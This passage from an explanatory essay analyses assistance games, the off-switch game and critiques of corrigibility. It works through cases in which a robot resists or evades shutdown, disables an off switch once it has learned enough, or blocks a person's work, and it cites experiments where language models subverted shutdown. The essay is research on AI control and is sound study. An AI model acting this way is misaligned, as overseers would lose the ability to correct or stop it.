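Critics doubt that building uncertainty about the objective into machines is worthwhile yet. Engineers know how to give a machine an objective through labelled examples or a measurable reward, but it is much less clear how to specify something as abstract as "what this person prefers". For many existing systems, the uncertainty might add complexity without a clear benefit. Russell can accept this for narrow tasks, where his special case applies. He and his critics disagree mainly about how many tasks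 are narrow enough, and the answer changes as machines become able to affect more of the world. The difficulty of building the alternative is a practical reason to keep using the standard model, but it doesn't make a misspecified objective safer.

### Should machines reason about ends?

Wright and Sparks agree with Russell that the standard model is wrong but think he should have gone further. They criticize instrumental reason, which takes ends as given and finds efficient means to them. They describe the standard model as an extreme form of it and Russell's proposal as an important retreat from it, because his machine has to work out which ends to pursue. But the machine does so only by finding out what people want. If people want something pointless, a machine that brings it about efficiently still succeeds by Russell's standard, though Wright and Sparks would not call it intelligent.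 They want machines that respond to normative reasons, which are considerations that bear on whether an end is good.

Russell wants a machine to be uncertain about people's ends so that it will seek guidance and let people switch it off. Wright and Sparks agree that this uncertainty is essential, but they find its role in his account ad hoc and say it isn't clear what kind is required. They argue that if intelligence includes reflecting on reasons, we can explain why a machine should be uncertain and about what. They do not ask for autonomy in Kant's sense, which requires a freedom that machines may never have.

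Their description of Russell's view is largely accurate. He traces AI's idea of rationality to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means, not ends. His new model changes whose ends the machine serves and requires the machine to learn what those ends are, but not to judge whether they are good.

Russell had already rejected a cruder proposal, that designers should let an AI system choose its own objectives. He replied that the criteria by which it chose would be higher-level objectives, which designers would also have to get right. "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel", he wrote. This only partly answers Wright and Sparks, who want the machine to choose for good reasons, not in whatever way it likes. But someone would still have to build a machine that recognizes good reasons, and people disagree about what those are. A flaw in that ability could do as much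 damage as a flaw in U, and it could be harder to correct, because a machine that judged its owner's ends to be bad would have less reason to accept the owner's corrections.

Wright and Sparks have a stronger case when a person wants to hurt someone else, since a machine that served only that person would help them do it. Russell lists the preferences of evil people as an open problem, under the question of how a machine should act when its decisions affect several people. If the machine also counts the victims' preferences, it may have reason to refuse without judging any goal as good or bad.

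Counting everyone's preferences does not help when everyone wants the same bad thing. Russell considers one such case, in which people let machines run their civilization and gradually become feeble. He suggests that machines might stand back to respect people's wish to stay vigorous, but that people find exertion tiring and might design machines that help a little too much. His answer relies on people having a long-term preference for vigour. Without it, his machine would have no reason to stand back, whereas a machine that responded to normative reasons might still do so.

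## Assistance games, in which the machine does not know the objective

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sums up his alternative to the standard model as a machine that serves only human preferences, does not know them at first and learns about them from human behaviour. Assistance games express this idea mathematically. In the simplest ones, the machine's best strategy is to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off. Critics have shown that this result depends on the designer supplying a good model of what people might want and how they behave.

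### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for one person and one robot. It consists of:

- a set of world states, s
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set of possible values for θ, the preference parameter, which fixes what the person wants
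- a reward function, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), which scores each step for both players
- a prior, which gives a probability to each combination of starting state and θ
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a prior that the person and the robot both know. Only the person sees θ, which never changes. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. They always receive the same reward.

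Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules don't require either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

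Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. With this robot, she does best to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar benefit from teaching in a simulated navigation task, where robots learned more from demonstrations chosen to be instructive than from efficient ones.

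They also proved that the players lose nothing if the robot bases its actions only on the current state and its present probabilities for θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

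### Why the robot cannot just average the objectives

A drinks robot that optimized the average of its owner's possible preferences would make tea even after a request for coffee. A robot with three possible actions shows how much averaging can cost. Suppose θ has two equally likely values:

| Action | Worth if θ = 1 | Worth if θ = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| b | −10 | 10 | 0 |
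| c | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Action c is best under the averaged objective, with a score of 2. If the robot can first watch the person and learn which θ is correct, it can choose a or b accordingly and score 10. The averaged objective cannot represent this option because it gives a and b a score of 0 whatever the person does.

The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. If watching the person points to the right θ with probability q, acting on that evidence earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which is more than 2 whenever q is above 0.6.

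Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that averaging is correct again once the person has demonstrated a task and left the robot to work alone, because the robot can no longer learn about θ.

### The same game as a bounded-optimality problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not compare their game with bounded optimality, but Russell and Subramanian's 1995 definition covers it without any change. Each environment in the environment class consists of a starting state, a value of θ and a rule for how the person behaves. θ belongs to the environment's hidden state, so it affects the person's behaviour and the score, but the robot's sensors never report it. The prior supplies the probability of each environment. The performance measure adds up the discounted rewards over the whole history:

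U(h, θ) = Σ γ<sup>t</sup> R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>H,t</sub>, a<sub>R,t</sub>; θ)

Here γ is the discount factor and t counts the steps. With a single starting state, a program's value is

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(θ) × V(l, M, E<sub>θ</sub>)

As before, the designer looks for the program with the highest V, and U is a fixed function that the designer writes down. But the robot cannot calculate its own score, because it never observes θ.

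The best program need not represent uncertainty about the objective either. Suppose that in the three-action example the person points left when θ is 1 and right when θ is 2. A program that does a when she points left and b when she points right scores 10, the highest possible score, without containing any probabilities or a list of objectives. If the robot's hardware is too slow to recognize the gesture in time, the best program does c and scores 2. The definition therefore handles limited computing power and an unknown objective together.

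Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the person is a player, not just part of the environment. They look for the best pair of strategies, as if the person and the robot could agree on a plan before the person sees θ, though they acknowledge that nobody can program the person. Bounded optimality selects only the robot's program, so the designer has to state how the person will behave. This is straightforward if the person only reacts to the robot's actions. But the person making office supplies chose her items because she knew how the robot would interpret them, which depends on its program. The designer therefore has to score each program together with the behaviour it would lead the person to adopt.

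An assistance game can also remove the conflict between better hardware and the intended objective. In slides from 2020, Russell wrote that under the old model a better AI produces a worse outcome, and that in an assistance game it produces a better one. If U(h, θ) really does express what people want, a faster machine's bounded-optimal program scores at least as high by their standard as a slower machine's. But this guarantee requires the designer to get three things right:

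- **The prior.** The designer has to list the possible values of θ, define the reward under each and assign probabilities. The robot can never learn a value that has probability zero, whatever the person does.
- **A model of the person.** The designer has to specify how someone with each θ would behave. If the person in the three-action example points at the option she wants to avoid, the robot that follows her gesture scores −10 every time.
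- **Whose preferences count.** Suppose θ is 1 for one member of a household and 2 for another. Action a is worth 10 to one and −10 to the other. If both count equally, c is best. If one person's preferences have more than 60% of the weight, the robot should give that person their favourite and the other their worst outcome.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the objective after someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In their game between a robot and a person, the robot is considering an act but does not know what the act is worth to her. It can switch itself off, perform the act without giving her a chance to intervene, or defer to her. If it defers, it announces the act and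 waits, and she either lets it proceed or switches it off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Nature draws the act's worth from a probability distribution, and only the person learns the result. In the terms of bounded optimality, this draw selects one environment from the environment class.

Suppose the act is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off earns 0. If the robot defers to a person who always decides correctly, it earns 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of 7.

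Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting without asking her or doing nothing. She allows the act if its worth is above zero and stops it if its worth is below zero, so the result is always the larger of the act's worth and zero. The average of those results cannot be lower than the act's average worth, which the robot would get by acting without asking, or lower than zero, which it would get by doing nothing. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad, even when the robot is almost certain that the act is good.

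The argument works because the person's decision depends on what the act is worth to her. If a random power cut stopped the robot a third of the time instead, waiting to see whether it happened would reduce the expected value from 1 to two thirds, so the robot would do better to act immediately.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, she blocks some good acts and permits some bad ones, and deferring earns

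0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε

This is more than 1 as long as she errs less than about 46% of the time, so the robot should defer even to someone who does only slightly better than a coin toss. A more confident robot is much less tolerant of mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the act is good | Act | Switch off | Defer, no errors | Defer, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6.35 |
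| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.395 |

At a probability of 0.99, the robot should stop deferring once the person errs more than about 2% of the time. If 0.99 is accurate, this serves her well. If the correct probability is 0.7, the robot expects to earn 9.7 for her by acting but earns only 1 on average, while deferring would have earned 6.35.

Treating every mistake as equally likely is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the act's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of deferring is

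Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness of the person's decision) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the human is to permit the robot's act when it is worth slightly more to her. The robot therefore has the most reason to defer when it is very uncertain and her decisions closely track what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions are poor evidence of whether it is driving safely, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

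A robot can be too uncertain about what its customer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of the customer's preferences. When they made it trust the signal less than it should, it had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value. It produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. The loss of value was greater when the robot had more possible acts, because it had to use what it knew about the customer to decide which one to propose. A designer who follows bounded optimality would therefore choose a robot that defers only when deference is worthwhile by the designer's own estimates.

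### When the robot's idea of good is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is most needed when the designer has made a mistake, but the proof assumes the designer has made none. In one of Carey's examples, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The person knows θ and recommends an action. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the risky action appear worth 54 when θ is 1.

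The faulty robot can learn θ perfectly and still choose the risky action every time, because it expects that action to earn at least 2 whatever θ is. A working robot that follows good advice earns 1.5 on average, while a faulty one loses 24. The average across all robots is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 24 = −1.05, so the person would be better off with no robot.

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Suppose the person can order the robot to shut down after it chooses the risky action, and that shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot expects at least 2 if it continues, so it ignores the order. Carey shows that the game becomes worthwhile if the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order. The person can then recommend the safe action every time and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

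But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the order applies will do so. Carey considers two rewards for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even working robots shut themselves down, so they produce nothing of value. A reward equal to what the robot expects to get by continuing works if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch, but fails if it gains even slightly.

Bounded optimality offers a partial answer, because the designer, not the robot, compares the programs. Carey's faulty robot does not know that its reward function may be wrong, but a designer can estimate that one robot in ten will have such an error. If the environment class includes this possibility, a program with hard-coded shutdown averages at least 0.9 and one without it averages at most −1.05. The designer needs only a rough idea of how bad the worst outcome is to see which program is better. This doesn't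 solve the problem of robots that avoid the switch, or help a designer who never considers the possibility of error.

### Learning enough to stop asking

Even a robot with no coding errors may stop deferring to people once it has learned enough about what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses this objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised in response to the work of Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The institute argues that deferring is only one way to learn what people want. A capable machine might find it more effective to study people until it can learn nothing more, and then act without them.

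In the off-switch game with a probability of 0.7, deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time has an expected value of 6.35 for the robot. If the robot can judge the act from her emails and past choices with an error rate of 1%, deciding for itself has an expected value of 7 − 13 × 0.01 = 6.87. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch before reading the emails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the limitation that, in their model, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective.

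If the robot's prior and its model of the person are correct, she benefits from this by her own standard, though she loses control over the decision. The result can be very bad if the prior leaves out what she wants. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It might learn which colour people like by watching them, but it would not learn that they do not want the paperclips.

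Learning can make such a robot perform worse than one that learns nothing. In the three-action example, suppose the true value of θ is a third one that the designer left out, under which a and b are both worth −10 and c is still worth 2. The robot treats everything the person does as evidence for one of the two values the designer included. Once it is confident enough in one of them, it chooses a or b and scores −10, whereas a robot that had learned nothing would have chosen c and scored 2.

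A capable robot may also resist being switched off before it has finished learning. It may expect to become confident later and then do a lot of good by its own standard, which being switched off now would prevent.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the fault lies in the prior, and that a bad prior can ruin any method that learns what people want. If the prior includes the person's real preferences and the robot interprets the evidence correctly, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. Critics answer that people want an off switch because they can't be sure the prior is right. The critics are right that uncertainty does not remove the need for a good prior. But their objection is strongest against a robot that has learned nearly everything it can, since a robot that still knows much less than people do about what they want has more reason to listen to them.

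### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a robot can refuse to defer even with a correct prior, if it thinks people's answers might mislead it. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount to her from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first is worth 40.5 on average. But if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

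The threshold depends strongly on Rob's confidence. In another version, Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. The same calculation shows that Rob should then ask if Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

The error rate at which Rob should stop asking also depends on the kind of mistakes Alice makes. In Neth's model, she is as likely to reject a hotel she would love as one she would barely accept. If she errs mainly in close cases, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, the confident Rob should keep asking as long as fewer than about 8% of her answers are wrong. The 1.2% threshold is therefore too low for someone who makes mostly small mistakes, but more realistic for someone who might lie or whom Rob might mishear.

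Neth also distinguishes learning Alice's answer, which leaves the robot free to choose any action, from deferring to her, which requires it to do as she says. If 2% of her answers are wrong, learning her answer does no harm, but Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But assistance games were supposed to spare the designer from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, the designer has to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than in a hotel booking. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in such a plan might carry it out without asking.

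Neth also argues that a robot might not value information at all. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its probabilities correctly on new evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. A robot with limited computing power also has reason to doubt that it will update correctly, because exact updating is intractable in general. Neth notes that any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

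This shows that deference is not guaranteed in general, but it doesn't show that failures will be common. Neth thinks they may be common because people often send misleading signals about what they want, and notes that a single failure could do permanent damage.

### When people cannot rank their options

Some apparent mistakes come from the way researchers ask questions. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who judges options by more than one standard. Suppose one hotel scores 8 for comfort and 4 for price, and another scores the reverse. She may have no settled view about which is better. If someone makes her choose, she may pick the comfortable one on Monday and the cheap one on Tuesday, depending on which standard she has in mind.

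A robot that assumes a person ranks everything on a single scale will treat reversals in her forced choices as errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what a person wants never does best by deferring to someone who makes errors. Forced choices can therefore give the robot a reason to bypass a person who made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on such choices.

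They propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options, and having the robot learn a separate score for each standard. Deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is then never dominated, meaning no other option is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. This is weaker than the original guarantee that deferring was the best choice. When two options are incomparable, the robot may have no clear reason either to defer or to act.

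Benavoli and colleagues also respond to the objection that exact updating is too hard for real machines. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. It sometimes deferred when it kept approximate probabilities, but never when it kept only its single best guess. Rough approximations led to much the same decisions as more accurate ones. This is good evidence that a robot can benefit from uncertainty without perfect calculations. It doesn't resolve Neth's point about guarantees, because in their own analysis, whether an uncertain robot defers to an error-prone person depends on the details.

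### Putting shutdown first

Several critics have concluded that the robot should obey a shutdown order whatever it believes about people's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt. The experiments show that resistance to shutdown is a real problem, but they do not test whether uncertainty about preferences would solve it, because the models were not playing assistance games.

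A robot may disobey an order even if its reward includes a bonus for obedience. If a task can be worth up to 10 and the bonus is 100, a robot that can complete eleven tasks by ignoring the order may gain more from them than from the bonus. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would make every obedient action infinitely good, so the robot could no longer distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

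Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and compares their usefulness only if they tie. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that when agents can switch themselves off or tamper with their own rewards, no single reward function can make them meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for accepting correction in every case. It instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

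Strict priority causes problems when the robot is uncertain about the effects of its actions. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

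But even a clear instruction can fail to reach the robot. If compliance always comes first, any action that makes the robot slightly more likely to hear a future shutdown order takes priority over every useful task, so the robot could spend all its time checking its microphone. The designer can prevent this by treating very small differences in that probability as ties, but then has to choose the threshold. Like the penalty for a misdirected letter, the threshold is a judgement about what matters, and the robot cannot correct it if it is wrong.

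## Assistants with limited computing power

The results on assistance games describe a robot that plays its best strategy. Computing that strategy exactly is feasible only in small games, so a practical assistant has to approximate it. Recent approximations work well in some much larger games. But a robot can lose its reason to ask before it acts, either because it uses an approximation or because asking takes time.

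### What an exact solution costs

In a general cooperative game, each player sees different things and has to reason about what the other may have seen. General algorithms for such games take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can solve the game for both players. The planner cannot see which combination of world state and θ it is in, and a game with 1,000 states and ten values of θ has 10,000 combinations.

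This planner has to choose an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person an action for each θ. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. In a cooking game from Malik and colleagues, θ is the recipe the person wants, and at each step both players add one of two ingredients or nothing. The planner has 3<sup>2</sup> × 3 = 27 options at each step with two possible recipes, and 3<sup>6</sup> × 3 = 2,187 with six.

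Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. The planner works backwards from the end of the game, so it has already computed how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. It can therefore calculate her best action for each θ directly, leaving only the robot's three actions to compare. The standard method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory with four. The new method solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

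Even with only three actions, an assistant has many possible plans, because each plan must give a response to everything the person might do. There are 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans, about 1.6 million three-step plans and about 10<sup>19</sup> four-step plans. A planner can discard many of them, but no known shortcut works in every game. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proved in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete, even if only the person's goal is hidden and every action has a predictable effect. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit.

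A planner can save time by considering only a sample of the beliefs that the robot might hold about θ. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most

(R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>) × ε<sub>B</sub> / (1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>

Here R<sub>max</sub> and R<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest rewards, γ is the discount factor, and ε<sub>B</sub> is the greatest distance from any belief the robot could reach to the nearest sampled belief. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, an error of at most 0.1 requires an ε<sub>B</sub> of 0.001. Covering every possible belief that closely takes about 1,000 sampled beliefs if θ has two possible values and more than half a million if it has three.

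### An assistant for 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals

Most earlier work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, presents a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person builds a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that has not seen the plan tries to help. Each of the world's 1,100 positions holds one of ten block types, including air. Placing or removing a block earns 1 if it brings the house closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the house farther from it.

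The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to build were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. One part of a neural network predicts the block type at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible moves.

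This replaces a probability for each of 10<sup>400</sup> houses with 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each position. Because the reward counts blocks one at a time, these are enough to estimate the value of a single move. They cannot represent correlations between blocks, such as the walls being either all stone or all wood.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that had not appeared in training:

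| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row fits bounded optimality well. After training, the assistant does just as well without the search, so nearly all the heavy computation can happen before anyone uses it. Russell and Subramanian likewise left the search for a good program to the designer.

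Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than without one. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. This is good evidence that an approximate assistant can be useful, but the game has no off switch, so the results are not evidence about shutdown.

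Laidlaw and colleagues made PPO slightly more helpful partly by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which made the reward less noisy. This approximation can defeat the purpose of the game. They warn that the assistant may gain by preventing the person from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero comes with no proof of how close it gets to the best strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Russell, provides such proofs for a simpler game that lasts T rounds. In each round, the person sees a new θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

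Assistance regret is the difference between what the players would have earned over the same rounds with the best fixed pair of strategies and what they actually earned. The person's strategy gives an action for each value of θ, and the assistant's gives a response to each of her actions. With ten values of θ and ten actions for each player, there are 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of strategies.

To avoid comparing them all, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's strategy as a menu. Each of the person's actions comes with a response, and she picks the combination that suits her current θ best. An extra item on a menu adds less when the menu already offers a lot. For problems with this property, efficient algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best result, or about 63%. The paper therefore bounds a weaker quantity:

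0.63 × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward the players earned)

The total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about T<sup>3/4</sup>, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on that average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new strategy through a series of actions, the growth rate falls to about √T, and halving the bound takes only four times as many. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard.

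A guarantee of 63% is too weak to ensure deference. In the off-switch example, where the act is worth either 10 or −20, rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 makes deferring worth 0.9 on average and acting without asking worth 0.7. Since 63% of 0.9 is about 0.57, a robot that never asks meets the guarantee. A good algorithm would probably do better in such a small game, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

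The theorem also assumes a lot about the person, who must follow her own learning algorithm that plans for both players. The assistant must observe the true reward after every round. The sequence of θ must be fixed before play begins, so the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want. The paper leaves open the case closest to the original game, in which one θ lasts through a long interaction.

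### Reading an action as a message

A robot can sometimes learn a person's goal from a single action if it considers why she chose that action over the alternatives. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a person and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

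Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 0.25, and the person places her block at the side. A simple robot assumes that she ignores it when she builds. Under that assumption, she would always choose the side for shape A, but only half the time for shape B. The probability of shape A rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the robot still considers shape B more likely and puts its block on top. If she had started on top, the robot would have been certain of shape B, so she has no way to get shape A. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for shape A is below one third.

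A more sophisticated robot assumes that the person anticipates how the simple robot would respond. Suppose the simple robot sometimes makes mistakes, and copies her choice 40% of the time after a side block but only 12% of the time after a top block. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. Her average rewards are then:

| Her block | If she wants shape A | If she wants shape B |
|---|---|---|
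| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should choose the side for shape A and the top for shape B, so her choice reveals her goal. The sophisticated robot responds to a side block with another side block and completes shape A.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one extra round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has an action that identifies it and the person loses nothing by choosing that action. Their algorithm checks this condition and runs in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. But the condition requires at least as many actions as goals, and the building game has about 20,000 actions and 10<sup>400</sup> goals, so no single action could identify the house.

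The person also has to follow the convention. If she ignores the robot and wants shape B, she places her block at the side half the time, and the sophisticated robot then builds shape A. It therefore builds the wrong shape 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the simple robot. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot still gives people more control, because its response depends on what they do. This is an advantage for someone who learns the convention, but the method has been tested only in the two researchers' simulations.

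### When asking takes time

In the original off-switch game, the person answers at once. Suppose instead that she takes t seconds and that each second of delay lowers the score by c, as in Russell and Subramanian's fixed time costs. Acting immediately still earns 1 on average, but asking earns 7 − ct, so the robot should ask only if ct is below 6. If she takes 30 seconds to answer, the robot should ask when c is 0.1, because asking earns 4, but act immediately when c is 0.3, because asking earns −2.

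A bounded-optimal assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, and the designer's value for c, the penalty for delay, determines when. If the true penalty is 0.1 but the designer sets it to 0.3, the robot never asks. It then achieves an average value of 1 instead of a possible 4, and three times in ten it takes an action worth −20 that the user would have stopped.

A deadline can have the same effect even if waiting doesn't otherwise reduce the payoff. If the opportunity disappears after 10 seconds, asking a question that takes 30 seconds to answer is worth 0, so the robot does better by acting. Time pressure can also make a robot do nothing. If the act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, acting earns −5 on average and asking earns 5 − ct, so the robot should do nothing once ct exceeds 5.

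Faster hardware can make a robot ask less often. The loss from waiting is often the value of the other work the robot could be doing, so a robot that works ten times as fast loses ten times as much during the same wait. If c rises from 0.1 to 1, the robot loses 30 points instead of 3 while it waits 30 seconds for an answer, and it stops asking. The faster robot still scores at least as well as the slower one if the designer has measured this loss correctly, but the person has less control. Most of this effect disappears if the robot can do other work while it waits.

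### Which guarantees survive approximation

The guarantee about deferring to a person who makes no mistakes holds even if the robot approximates poorly, as long as asking carries no penalty, because the proof works for any probabilities the robot uses. But when the robot expects an act to be good on average, its only reason to ask is the chance that the act is harmful. If an approximation leaves out the harmful case, asking and acting look equally good to the robot, and any penalty for delay makes it act.

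Suppose an act is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth −0.1 on average and asking is worth 9.9. A robot with little time estimates these values by sampling 20 outcomes at random. With probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, the sample doesn't include the harmful outcome, and the robot's estimates show no benefit from asking. It would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of including the harmful outcome.

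Limited computing power is less of a problem if the robot already has a good summary of the risks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* proves that, in the game without time penalties, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the person's errors. A designer can work out the decision rule in advance, so the robot only has to estimate those five numbers. But it will estimate them wrongly if it never samples the rare disaster.

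Rough planning is much safer when people can easily ignore bad help. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli study games where this is possible, comparing a simple assistant that does not plan ahead with one that knows the person's goal from the start. The performance gap between them is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures the simple assistant's initial uncertainty about the goal. For a variant of the simple assistant, the worst-case gap grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so squaring the number of goals only doubles the bound. Bounds of this kind do not cover actions that the person cannot undo or ignore.

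The robots that follow several reward functions in strict order of priority, with accepting correction ranked above the task, also keep a guarantee, but a probabilistic one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that if the robot learns each reward function with a small error and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates any of the safety properties stays bounded. If attackers can modify the robot, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate those properties, but it is possible to check efficiently over a limited period.

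### Many people and many objectives

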